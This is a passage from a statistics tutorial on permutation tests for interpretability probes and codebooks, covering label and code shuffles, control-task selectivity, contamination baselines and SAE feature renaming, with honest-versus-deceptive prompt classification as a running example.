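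Keeping predictions fixed while shuffling labels is not safe with cross-validation, because every unit helps to train the probes that predict the other units. Suppose a probe ignores the activations and always predicts the more common label in its training data. A researcher tests it on four honest and four deceptive prompts, leaving out one prompt at a time. When a deceptive prompt is left out, the training data has four honest prompts and three deceptive ones, so the probe predicts "honest". When an honest prompt is left out, it predicts "deceptive", so all eight predictions are wrong.

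If the researcher keeps these predictions and shuffles the labels, only one of the 70 labellings gives zero correct and only one gives eight correct. A two-sided test then gives a p-value of 2/70 = 0.029, which appears to show a link between labels and activations, although the probe never used the activations. Refitting the probe after each shuffle gives zero correct every time, so the p-value is 1 and chance accuracy for this procedure is 0%, not 50%.

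| | Fixed predictions | Refitting |
|---|---|---|
| What the test covers | One trained probe | The whole procedure, including training |
| Data it needs | A separate test set | Any data set, including one used for cross-validation |
| Work per shuffle | Comparing two lists | Repeating every label-dependent step |
| Example | Kwon and colleagues: 1,000 test trials, 100,000 shuffles | Andrade: 28 participants, 200 shuffles |

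A researcher with 40 prompts usually can't spare enough of them for a useful test set, so refitting is the better choice. Fixed predictions are better for checking an existing probe, such as a published deception detector, on new prompts.

### Shuffling features within each class

A low p-value from a label shuffle shows that the features and labels are connected, but not whether the classifier needs to combine features to predict the label. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studies the label shuffle and a second test that addresses this question. The second test keeps the labels in place and shuffles each feature separately among units of the same class, so each feature keeps its relationship with the label but loses its relationship with the other features. The null hypothesis is that the features are independent of each other within each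 class.

Suppose a researcher has six honest and six deceptive prompts and two features that can be on or off. The classifier can learn any combination of the two, and the test statistic is its accuracy on all 12 prompts. The classifier separates both of the data sets below perfectly.

| Data | p-value, shuffling labels | p-value, shuffling features within classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive: both features on. Honest: both off. | 2/924 = 0.002 | 1 |
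| Deceptive: only A on in three prompts, only B on in three. Honest: both on in three, both off in three. | 6/924 = 0.006 | 2/400 = 0.005 |

In the first data set, all the prompts in a class have the same values, so shuffling within classes changes nothing. Either feature alone is enough to identify deception. In the second data set, each feature is on in half the prompts of each class, so neither identifies deception alone. The deceptive prompts are those with exactly one feature on, and shuffling within classes usually destroys this pattern.

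Rejecting the null hypothesis for the label shuffle means the classifier found a real link between features and labels. Rejecting the null for the within-class shuffle means its accuracy depends on how the features vary together. If only the label shuffle gives a low p-value, there is no evidence that the classifier needed more than each feature's separate contribution.

Activation dimensions often share noise, which a linear probe can cancel by subtracting one dimension from another. The within-class shuffle breaks this cancellation, which lowers the probe's accuracy. The test can therefore give a low p-value even if the network itself doesn't combine those dimensions to represent the label.

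### Control tasks and the selectivity score

Language researchers designed a different approach to random labels to deal with probes that memorise. A probe that identifies nouns and verbs might be using grammatical information in a model's activations, or it might recognise each word and have memorised its usual part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word in a large collection of text a random part of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe could therefore learn the labels only by memorising each word's label. They called this a control task and defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

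They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On layer 1, the linear probe and the network with 1,000 hidden units were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network was much better at memorising random labels. The network's high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Similarly, layer 1 gave slightly better accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in layer 1.

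Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorise from a given set of activations. It is not a p-value, which requires many relabellings, each as likely as the real labelling under the null hypothesis. The control labels don't meet this condition because a word like "love" has the same control label in every sentence, even though it is a noun in some and a verb in others.

Repeating the control task many times would not help much. With a large vocabulary, the control accuracies would probably stay close to 71% for the linear probe and 93% for the large network. Both probes would beat every repetition, so their results would look equally significant despite their different selectivity.

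Later work questioned this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that giving each word one random label creates an unnatural task, best solved by memorising each word's label and guessing the most common label for unfamiliar words. It proposed control functions, which alter the activations instead of the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This number also reflects how hard the task is to learn, so a probe that memorises scores worse, and the measure doesn't need the careful tuning that selectivity requires.

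*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributed the conflict to the assumption that high control accuracy must come from the probe alone. Activations that identify words clearly also make any word-by-word labelling easier to learn.

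Selectivity is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built control tasks in the original way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That goes too far, because selectivity only addresses memorisation. A probe that detects deception from prompt length could be highly selective, because it could do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

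In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) included control tasks in a study of step-by-step reasoning in language models. They copied activations from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Linear probes trained on these activations predicted this outcome with an average AUROC of 0.84 for one model and 0.80 for another across 25 tasks.

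The weakest probe had an AUROC of 0.52. A positive selectivity score for a probe that weak means little without a null distribution for how large a difference to expect by chance.

### Comparing a probe with a surface-feature baseline

Sometimes the researcher knows that two sets of text differ on the surface and wants to find out whether the activations contain anything more. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studied this problem in detecting contamination, which occurs when a model has seen benchmark questions during training. Braun trained a probe at each layer to distinguish the suspect questions from a reference set that the model should not have seen. The probe can succeed by recognising differences in topic or style, so Braun trained a second probe on nuisance features, which contain no trace of what the model has memorised:

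- the model's input embeddings, which represent tokens before any layer has processed them
- short sequences of characters
- simple measures such as length and the proportion of digits
- the probabilities that an unrelated language model gives to the text.

Excess separability is the balanced accuracy of the activation probe minus that of the nuisance probe, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two sets. It failed as a test statistic in simulations where the two sets differed on the surface but there was no contamination. With a 5% cut-off, a test of the largest excess across layers had a false positive rate of 3% with 96 nuisance features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200.

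A probe with more features to fit needs more data. As the number of nuisance features grew, the nuisance probe's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, so subtracting that accuracy removed less of the surface difference. Shuffling the labels could not correct for this because it breaks their link to all features, including the surface ones. Both probes then fall to about 50%, and the shuffled excess is close to zero.

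Braun therefore tested how accuracy changes from layer to layer. The statistic is a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, with weights that sum to zero. The nuisance accuracy is the same for every layer, so it cancels. For example, if accuracy is 0.80 at a late layer and 0.70 at an early one, and the nuisance accuracy is 0.60, the difference in excess accuracy is (0.80 − 0.60) − (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.10. Any other nuisance accuracy would give the same difference.

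Surface differences can also become easier for the probe to detect in later layers, which would look like contamination. To correct for this, Braun split another part of the reference set into two groups that differ on the surface, measured the probe's accuracy at each layer for this "placebo" comparison, and subtracted it. In simulations where surface differences became 50% stronger with depth, this reduced the false positive rate from 72% to 5%.

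On real models, the correction caused a new problem. The placebo depends on a random split of the reference set, but the permutation test held it fixed. When Braun repeated the split with different seeds, the placebo's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. Including this variation raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun reported no evidence of contamination in any of the models, even those that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. Rerunning only the label-dependent steps would not have revealed the problem, because the placebo never used the shuffled labels. The test also needs to account for the uncertainty in any random quantity estimated from the data.

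Braun also compared the permutation test, which refitted the probe, with a bootstrap that kept the trained probe fixed. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing items from the data with replacement. At the 5% cut-off, the permutation test gave false positive rates of 2.0% to 2.5%, and the bootstrap gave rates of 3.0% to 8.7%.

Another of Braun's checks, useful for any permutation test, is to split the reference set randomly in two, treat one half as suspect, and run the complete analysis. After 20 repetitions, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 0, something in the analysis is leaking information about the labels.

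### Refitting a ridge probe with one multiplication

Refitting can take a lot of computation. With 1,000 shuffles, five folds and 25 sets of activations (24 layers and the input embeddings), Braun's method would require 125,000 probe fits. A shortcut that uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights, avoids almost all of these fits.

Code the labels as −1 and +1. If X is the table of training activations, y is the list of training labels and λ is the size of the penalty, the probe's weights are

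w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The labels appear only at the end, and everything before them depends on the activations alone. The prediction for a held-out item is its activations multiplied by w, so it is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't change when the labels are shuffled.

For example, suppose four prompts have a single feature with values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and λ is 4. To predict the fourth prompt's label, the probe trains on the first three prompts. The sum of their squared values is 6, and adding λ gives 10, so w = (−2y₁ − y₂ + y₃)/10. Multiplying by the fourth prompt's value of 2 gives a prediction of −0.4y₁ − 0.2y₂ + 0.2y₃. With the labels −1, −1 and +1, this is 0.8. If a shuffle changes them to +1, −1 and −1, the same formula gives −0.4 without refitting the probe.

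Collecting these formulas for every item produces a matrix Π, with zeros wherever two items are in the same fold. Multiplying Π by the real labels y, or by a shuffled copy of them, gives the held-out predictions for those labels. The researcher computes Π once per layer for a given set of folds, and each shuffle takes one matrix-vector multiplication per layer. Braun estimates that with 1,000 items in each set, all 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

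The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, another common type of probe. Logistic regression passes the weighted activations through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and the best weights depend on the probabilities those same weights produce. No fixed matrix converts labels into predictions, so the computer has to refit the probe after each shuffle.

Braun uses the labels to tune λ on part of the training data, so a Π built with that λ depends on them. The simplest solution is to fix λ in advance. A researcher who wants to tune it can compute the matrices for several values of λ, then choose among them again after every shuffle without refitting.

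## Building the null by shuffling codes

The previous section described shuffling the labels while keeping the activations in place. A researcher can also keep the labels in place and shuffle the codes. Papers use "shuffled codes" for several operations, each of which tests a different claim, so a reader can't tell what a p-value means from the phrase alone.

| Operation | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it tests |
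|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigning whole codes among items | Each code as a unit, and how many items have it | The link between codes and items, including the items' labels | The codes carry information about the items or their labels |
| Shuffling each dimension separately among items | The values of each feature, and how often it is on | The link between codes and items, and which features occur together | Features occur together more (or less) than chance would produce |
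| Renaming codes by one fixed rule | Which items share a code, and all the counts | The match between a code's name and what a decoder does with it | A decoder relies on the codes' identities |

The renaming rule is a bijection, which means that every code gets exactly one new name and no two codes get the same one.

### Reassigning three codes among twelve items

Suppose a network assigns one of three codes to each of 12 items. The six items of class 1 have the codes A, A, A, A, A and C, and the six items of class 2 have B, B, B, B, C and C. The test statistic is mutual information, which measures how much knowing an item's code reduces uncertainty about its class:

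I = Σ p(class, code) × log₂ [ p(class, code) / (p(class) × p(code)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of class and code that occurs.

With two equally common classes, the uncertainty about an item's class is 1 bit before its code is known. Items with code A are always in class 1 and items with code B are always in class 2, so those codes leave no uncertainty. One of the three items with code C is in class 1, so that code leaves 0.918 bits. A quarter of the items have code C, so the average uncertainty left is 0.230 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.230 = 0.770 bits.

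There are 924 ways to choose which six items belong to class 1. Six of them reach 0.770 bits. In three of these, class 1 contains all the A's and one C, and in the other three it contains all the B's and two C's. None of the 924 gives a higher value, because groups of five, four and three items can't combine to make exactly six. The p-value is 6/924, or 0.0065.

This calculation shuffled the labels, but shuffling the codes gives the same p-value. Mutual information depends only on how many items have each pair of class and code. If a shuffle σ gives item i the code of item σ(i), it produces the pairs (yᵢ, c_σ(i)). Leaving the codes in place and moving label yᵢ to item σ(i) produces the same pairs. Every code shuffle therefore matches a label shuffle, and the two null distributions are identical. There are 27,720 distinct arrangements of the codes, and 180 of them reach 0.770 bits, so the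 p-value is again 180/27,720 ≈ 0.0065.

### Why a score that cannot be negative needs a shuffled baseline

Mutual information is never below zero, so chance can only push it upwards. Across the 924 reassignments, it averages 0.155 bits, and the lowest value is 0.033. No shuffle can produce zero, because five A's and three C's can't be split evenly between the two classes, so zero is not a suitable chance baseline for the real 0.770 bits.

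The size of the bias depends on how many codes share the data. This table shows the average mutual information after shuffling when 12 items, six in each class, are divided equally among the codes:

| Codes in use | Items per code | Average after shuffling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.249 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.455 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.000 |

In the last row, every item has its own code, so the code determines the item's class. The mutual information is the full 1 bit for both the real labels and any shuffled ones, and the p-value is 1. A large codebook applied to a few dozen prompts comes close to this, so its high score is little evidence that the codes track the class.

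For large samples, the bias is about (K − 1)(C − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of codes, C the number of classes and n the number of items. The formula gives 0.120 bits for the example with A, B and C, where the true average is 0.155, and 0.66 bits for 12 separate codes, where the true average is 1. It is least accurate in small experiments, where the bias is largest, so computing the average from the shuffles is better.

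Subtracting that average from the real score gives 0.770 − 0.155 = 0.615 bits, which is a fairer number to report beside the p-value. It probably underestimates the true information, because the average comes from data with no link between class and code, and the upward bias is smaller when the link is so strong that some combinations of the two never occur.

Other scores that ignore direction have the same problem. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, studied how people tell human writing from text by GPT-5. One index, overlap, measured how much the judges relied on informative features of the text, whether or not they interpreted those features correctly. A second, alignment, accounted for direction. When the task was to pick out the human response, human judges had an overlap of 0.572 (p = 0.320) and an alignment of 0.346 (p = 0.026). Overlap was higher but gave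 weaker evidence, most likely because an index that ignores direction is well above zero even when judges use features at random.

### When moving codes differs from moving labels

Shuffling the codes and shuffling the labels give the same null distribution only if the statistic depends on nothing but the labels and codes. Any other property of an item stays paired with its label when the codes are shuffled, and with its code when the labels are shuffled.

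For example, shuffling labels across cross-validation folds that were balanced on the real labels can make the p-value too small, as the previous section explained. Reassigning the codes avoids this problem because every label stays in its fold.

Shuffling labels and shuffling codes also have different effects when a decoder learns to reconstruct each item's activations from its code and a probe then predicts the class from the reconstruction. Shuffling the labels doesn't affect the decoder, which never used them, so only the probe needs refitting. Shuffling the codes means refitting the decoder too, on mismatched codes and items. With no pattern to learn, the decoder will produce something close to the average item every time. The resulting null distribution assumes that the codes carry no information about the items, which is a much stronger assumption than that they carry no information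 about the class. The label shuffle is therefore the better choice for testing a claim about the class.

A third variable such as prompt length has a similar effect. In the 12 prompts from the section on what may be shuffled, five of the six long prompts and one of the six short ones were deceptive. To test whether the codes add anything to length, a researcher can use conditional mutual information, which measures the information codes provide about the label once length is known. Length leaves only 0.650 bits of uncertainty about these labels, so the score can't be higher than that. Shuffling the codes keeps this limit. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to length and raises the limit to 0.931 bits on average, so the real score is compared with shuffled scores that usually have a higher limit.

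Reassigning codes lowers the probe's accuracy to chance but leaves a surface-feature baseline unchanged, which can be a worse defect than that of shuffling labels. In Braun's contamination study, shuffling the labels reduced both the activation probe and the surface-feature baseline to about 50%. Suppose the baseline's real accuracy is 60%. If Braun had reassigned the activations instead, the probe would have fallen to 50% while the baseline stayed at 60%, so the shuffled difference between them would have been about −10 points. A probe trained on the unshuffled activations would then have looked significant even if it was no better than the baseline.

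Shuffling only among items of equal length preserves the links between label and length and between code and length. Shuffling labels is then again equivalent to shuffling codes, as long as the statistic uses only label, code and length.

### Shuffling each dimension separately

Some codes, such as sparse feature vectors or messages of several symbols, have multiple dimensions. Shuffling each dimension separately gives an item a code with values from different items. This breaks up combinations of values as well as the link between codes and labels, so a low p-value could come from the combinations or from the link.

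Suppose a feature is on in all four deceptive prompts and off in all four honest ones, and the test statistic is the total number of active features in the deceptive prompts. Shuffling whole codes among the prompts gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. Now add a second feature that is an exact copy of the first. Shuffling whole codes still gives 1/70, which is correct because the copy adds no information. Shuffling each dimension separately gives (1/70)² = 1/4,900, or 0.0002, because the two features must now match the labels independently. This p-value is too small for the same reason as in the earlier example of duplicated tokens. Features in real networks are rarely exact copies, but many are correlated, so shuffling each dimension separately is a poor test of whether codes and labels are linked.

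Shuffling codes is the right way to test whether features occur together, and it doesn't use the labels. Suppose two features are each on in six of 12 items, and five items have both. If the researcher shuffles one feature and leaves the other in place, 37 of the 924 possible arrangements have an overlap of at least five, so the p-value is 0.040. Two features could occur together just because both respond to deception. The within-class shuffle from Ojala and Garriga, described in the previous section, would show whether they still occur together among prompts with the same label.

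### Renaming codes and the decoders that depend on their names

In the example with 12 items, suppose the researcher renames A as B, B as C, and C as A. The same items still share a code, so the sum that defines mutual information has the same terms in a different order and still equals 0.770 bits. Every renaming gives that value, so the p-value is 1 however strong the link between codes and classes is. Any probe that treats the codes as unordered categories also gives a p-value of 1 if the researcher refits it after each renaming, because it learns the new names.

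Renaming the codes becomes informative when something downstream has already fixed what each name means. Suppose an earlier experiment produced the rule "A means class 1, and B or C means class 2", which classifies 11 of the 12 items correctly. The three names can be assigned in six ways, including the original, and these give 11, 11, 5, 5, 2 and 2 correct. Two of the six match the real result, so the p-value is 2/6 = 0.33. Reassigning codes among the items instead gives a p-value of 7/924 = 0.008 for the same rule and accuracy.

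The two p-values are consistent because they come from tests of different null hypotheses. The first experiment has only three names, so it can't rule out that the rule fits them by luck. The second shows that a lucky assignment of codes to items poorly explains the accuracy. The number of renamings depends on the number of codes, not items, so a codebook with eight entries allows 40,320 renamings even if the experiment has only a few items.

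Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, applied a renaming to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in which each feature has its own direction. Its decoder adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct the activation. The experiment had the following steps:

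1. Run 32-token stretches of web text through a language model up to a chosen layer.
2. Encode the activation with an existing SAE and keep the 64 largest features.
3. Draw one random bijection of the whole dictionary and use it for every input. If feature 12 becomes feature 9,041, then 9,041 gets the value that 12 had.
4. Decode the result, put it back into the model, and let the remaining layers predict the next token.
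5. Measure the reconstruction-loss gap, the absolute difference between the model's prediction loss with its own activation and its loss with the reconstructed one.

The renaming keeps the number of active features and their values the same for every input, so neither can explain a change in the loss. Shuffling each dimension separately would not have allowed this conclusion, because with thousands of rarely active features, the number active per input would have ranged from roughly 48 to 80 instead of staying at 64.

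The loss gap increased substantially for all three models tested, GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The current version of the paper shows the increases in a graph but doesn't state their sizes. An earlier version, which drew a new permutation for every input, reported average increases of about 6.5, 8.5 and 9.5 bits respectively. These are very large, given that guessing uniformly among all of GPT-2 Small's tokens gives a loss of only about 15.6 bits and the unshuffled gap for Llama-3-8B at the layer tested was 0.92 bits.

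Unlike a fixed renaming, a new permutation for every input makes the same name refer to different features on different inputs, so it would also destroy any mutual information between features and labels. The difference matters less for a frozen decoder. If both versions draw from the whole dictionary, each input gets a random set of features either way, and the average loss should be similar.

The earlier version took the result as evidence that the features carry meaning. In the more careful current version, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that a learned dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to renaming. They are right, because a decoder trained with one set of names should fail with another. The result shows that the decoder relies on feature identities. This is a useful check that the SAE is doing something specific to each input, but it is easy to pass.

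The experiment also doesn't provide a p-value, because one renaming is a single draw from the null distribution. If the real run counts as one of the shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. With increases this large, few people would doubt the effect, but a smaller effect would need many renamings. It would also help to rename features only within groups that are active about equally often, because a free renaming gives common features the directions of rare ones, which could raise the loss by itself.

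### A video codebook with one unusual video in twenty

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) asked whether the video model V-JEPA 2 represents physical differences between actions. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the activations for hidden parts of a video. Liu froze the model and trained an eight-entry codebook on its activations for 48 short videos of five actions. Each video has 1,568 tokens, and its code is the codebook entry that the most tokens match.

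Liu compared three pairs of actions with mutual information and a chi-squared test, the standard textbook test for tables of counts. The p-values were 0.000119, 0.000119 and below 10⁻¹⁰. However, there were at most ten videos of each action, and nearly all of them had the same code, entry 5. The percentages Liu reports fit ten videos per action, with the following numbers outside entry 5:

| Comparison | Videos outside entry 5 | Published p-value | Exact p-value, shuffling labels among videos |
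|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | 0 and 1 | 0.000119 | 1 |
| Kite flying and high jump | 1 and 0 | 0.000119 | 1 |
| Marching and archery | 3 and 0 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.21 |

In the first two comparisons, 19 of the 20 videos have the same code, entry 5. Every shuffle leaves one action with ten of these videos and the other with nine, so the mutual information never changes and the p-value is 1. In the third comparison, all three unusual videos are of marching. Of the 184,756 ways to divide 20 videos into two groups of ten, 38,896 put all three in the same group, so the p-value is 0.21.

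These counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages, but they reproduce the published mutual information of 0.036 and 0.117 if the unit is nats (natural logarithms), not bits as stated. They also suggest that the tiny p-values came from counting each video 16 times, since Liu sampled 16 frames per video. Counted that way, a chi-squared test with the usual correction for small tables gives 0.000119. Liu acknowledges that the tests treated related observations as independent and that the effective sample is about nine or ten videos per action.

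Another baseline in the study also failed to reveal the problem. Liu ran 30 random-noise inputs through the model and codebook, found almost no mutual information, and reported that the real scores were 3.6 million to 11.7 million times higher. The formula for this ratio adds 0.00000001 to the noise score to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing 0.036 by that constant gives 3.6 million, so the ratio reflects the constant, not the strength of the evidence. Shuffling the labels gives a much higher baseline. For marching and archery, it averages 0.103 bits, compared with a real score of 0.169 bits.

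Liu notes that noise inputs and shuffled labels test different things, and leaves the permutation test for future work on the grounds that the chi-squared p-values are too small for it to matter. A permutation test on the reconstructed counts would have changed the conclusion for all three comparisons. It would also have taken very little computation, because the codebook was trained without the action labels and could have stayed fixed while the labels were shuffled.

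One decision about the pipeline did depend on the labels. An earlier version averaged the tokens at each time step, and its p-value for archery and bowling was 0.357. Liu cites this result and poor use of the codebook as reasons to keep the tokens separate. A researcher who chooses between pipelines partly by their p-values has to repeat that choice for each shuffle.

Counting the codes would have shown the limit before any test. With ten videos per action and one dominant code, the smallest possible p-value depends on how many videos have some other code. It is 0.47 with two such videos, 0.21 with three, 0.087 with four and 0.033 with five. The p-value can therefore fall below 0.05 only if at least five videos, all of the same action, have a code other than the dominant one. A codebook that spreads the videos more evenly would allow smaller p-values, though the researcher should choose its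 size without looking at the labels.

### Scrambling dimensions within each condition

Some claims are about how activations are arranged rather than whether a label can be read from them. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave language models a game with four nonsense words. The model had to answer "left" or "right" to each word, and occasionally all the correct answers switched without warning. A model that has learned that the answers switch together can correct all four after one mistake. Zeng and Wang tested whether models that did this represented the current rule in the same way for different words, responses and rewards.

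The researchers sorted the activations into eight conditions, one for each combination of rule, response and reward, and computed three scores. Decoding accuracy is how well a probe distinguishes two groups of conditions. Cross-condition generalisation is how well the probe distinguishes them on conditions left out of its training data. The parallelism score measures whether the difference between two groups points in the same direction across conditions.

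Zeng and Wang shuffled the labels for decoding accuracy. For the other two scores, they drew a separate random order of the dimensions for each condition and applied it to every trial in that condition. This procedure is closer to renaming than to the dimension shuffle in the table above. Every trial keeps all its values, and trials in the same condition still resemble each other, but dimension 7 in one condition no longer corresponds to dimension 7 in another. This removes any direction the conditions share but leaves them easy to tell apart. A label shuffle would not work here because it would also destroy the probe's ability to separate the conditions.

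The parallelism score needs this kind of baseline because it is biased upwards. For each division of the conditions into two groups of four, there are 24 ways to pair the conditions in one group with those in the other, and the score uses the pairing that gives the most parallel directions. The highest of the 24 values will usually be above zero even if there is no shared direction.

This null distribution is still not hard to beat. Scrambling removes everything the conditions have in common, including patterns unrelated to the rule. If the researcher first reduces the activations to principal components, which are ordered by variance, scrambling also moves the largest values into dimensions where they never occur in real data. So a network could pass because its activations have the same general layout in every condition.

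The study's main comparison also relies on a second null. The researchers compared sessions in which the model inferred the switch with sessions in which it didn't, and shuffled that label among whole sessions 10,000 times. Before each new word appeared, the parallelism score for the rule was about 0.70 in sessions with inference and 0.60 in those without, and the difference remained significant after correction for 35 comparisons. However, the sessions came from only 11 models, and larger models made the inference more often, so shuffling sessions freely across models could mix up differences between sessions with differences between models. Shuffling within each model would separate them.

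### Shuffling the pairing between two networks

Researchers can also reassign codes to compare two networks when there are no labels. The second network's activations take the place of the labels, and the shuffle breaks their pairing with the first network's codes.

In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) trained two networks to play a game in which a sender describes an image with a short string of invented symbols and a receiver picks the image out from a set. The sender has its own module for reading messages. To find out whether it represented messages in the same way as the receiver's module, the researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar each pair of items is within each network, then scores from 0 to 1 how well the two sets of similarities agree.

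The CKA was between 0.924 and 0.965 on four image collections. Samiei and colleagues then shuffled the order of the items in the receiver's activations 1,000 times, which paired each message in the sender with a random message in the receiver. The average CKA fell to between 0.003 and 0.006, and no shuffle reached the real score, so each p-value was 1/1,001. Renaming the dimensions would have been useless here, as it was for mutual information, because it doesn't change how similar any two items are and so leaves the CKA the same.

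The null hypothesis is that the two modules have nothing in common, which is unlikely for networks that learned to communicate with each other. Rejecting it doesn't show that the modules would make the same decisions, as Samiei and colleagues acknowledge. Shuffling only among images of the same category would be a harder test, because they could get a high CKA just by separating dogs from cars.

With few items, the shuffled CKA can be far from zero. For example, linear CKA is about 0.998 for eight prompts and two unrelated networks whose activations are 4,000 dimensions of pure noise. In so many dimensions, all the prompts are almost equally far apart in both networks, so the two sets of similarities agree. Every shuffle gives roughly the same value, so the permutation test correctly detects no relationship between the networks, but a reader who saw only the 0.998 would think they were nearly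 identical.

Researchers who study invented languages often use a related score, topographic similarity. It is the correlation, across all pairs of items, between how different two items are and how different their messages are. A high score suggests that the language is compositional, meaning that parts of a message correspond to parts of what it describes. The matching permutation test is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967 for studying clusters of disease. It shuffles whole messages among the items and recomputes the correlation.

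Suppose there are four items, and a language describes them perfectly:

| Item | Message |
|---|---|
| Red circle | ax |
| Red square | ay |
| Blue circle | bx |
| Blue square | by |

For each pair of items, the number of properties that differ equals the number of symbols that differ in their messages, so the correlation across the six pairs is 1. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the items, and eight of them, including the original, give a correlation of 1. For example, swapping "a" and "b" everywhere produces an equally good language. The p-value is 8/24, or 0.33, so four items can't provide significant evidence of compositionality even when the language is perfect.

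The six distances are not independent, because each item contributes to three of them, and most ways of shuffling them do not correspond to any assignment of the messages. Shuffling them as if they were independent would give a p-value of 1/15, or 0.067. The gap between shuffling distances and shuffling messages grows quickly, since n items have n(n − 1)/2 distances. Adding a third colour and a third shape gives nine items, and a perfect language for them has a Mantel p-value of 72/362,880, or 0.0002. A small increase in the number of items can therefore be enough to make the test useful.

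## Choosing between a shuffle and a textbook distribution

The shuffles so far have taken the null distribution from the data, whereas textbook tests take it from a formula. A formula needs almost no computation and can return any p-value, not just multiples of 1/70, but it relies on assumptions that can't be checked in a small experiment. This table applies both approaches to the eight scored prompts and the twelve coded items from earlier sections.

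| Data and statistic | Textbook test | Textbook p-value | Shuffle p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight prompts, difference in averages, two-sided | t-test | 0.027 | 4/70 = 0.057 |
| Eight prompts, 7 of 8 correct, one-sided | Binomial | 0.035 | 5/70 = 0.071 |
| Twelve items, class against code | Chi-squared | 0.0094 | 6/924 = 0.0065 |
| Twelve items, mutual information | G-test | 0.0016 | 6/924 = 0.0065 |

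For the second row, we assume that earlier work set the cut-off between 3 and 4, so there is no search to repeat after each shuffle.

### Where the gaps come from

The t-test divides the difference in averages by its estimated standard error, which gives t = 3.5 / 1.21 = 2.90. The test has 6 degrees of freedom because it estimates two averages from eight scores. If both groups are independent draws from the same bell curve, t is at least 2.90 in either direction 2.7% of the time.

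Most of the gap between the t-test's p-value of 0.027 and the shuffle's 0.057 comes from discreteness. The observed deceptive total is 25. Totals of 24, 25 and 26 give t values of 2.12, 2.90 and 4.38, and no values between these are possible. The shuffle's p-value includes the whole probability of a total of 25, while the t-test's includes only the area under the smooth t curve from 2.90 onward. Starting that area at a total of 24.5, halfway between 24 and 25, raises the t-test's p-value to 0.049. The remaining difference comes from the shape of the curve.

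As with the one-sided test earlier, a 5% cut-off gives the two-sided shuffle a false positive rate of only 2.9%. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, describe a way to raise the rate to 5% by deciding borderline cases with a random draw. For the eight prompts, the draw would reject the null hypothesis with 75% probability. Few researchers would want to publish a conclusion that depended on such a draw, so they usually accept the cautious p-value. The resulting loss of power shrinks as the sample grows. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show that in large samples a permutation test has essentially the same power as the classical test.

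The binomial test treats the eight calls as eight coin flips, which could all come out right. Here at most seven calls can be correct, because the cut-off marks five prompts as deceptive and only four are.

The chi-squared test takes the difference between each count and the count expected if class and code were unrelated, squares it, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. For the twelve items the sum is 9.33, with 2 degrees of freedom. The p-value comes from a smooth curve that is accurate when the expected counts are large. A common rule is that they should be at least 5, but here they are 2.5, 2 and 1.5.

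The resulting error can make the p-value too large or too small. At 9.33, the curve's p-value is too large because the curve continues to infinity, while no arrangement of these codes gives a higher value. At the next value down, 9.00, it is too small: the curve gives 0.011 and the shuffle gives 14/924 = 0.015. The G-test, which is the textbook test for mutual information, uses the same curve and gives 0.0016 for the arrangements that score 9.33, so the two textbook p-values there differ by a factor of nearly six. The shuffle gives the same p-value for both statistics because the same six arrangements are the most extreme on each.

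### When the formula has the wrong centre

A textbook distribution can also be centred in the wrong place. Ritzwoller and colleagues discuss a 1985 study of the "hot hand" in basketball, the belief that players are more likely to score after a run of successes. College players took 100 shots each. The researchers compared each player's success rate after several hits in a row with the rate after several misses, and found no hot hand using a t-test.

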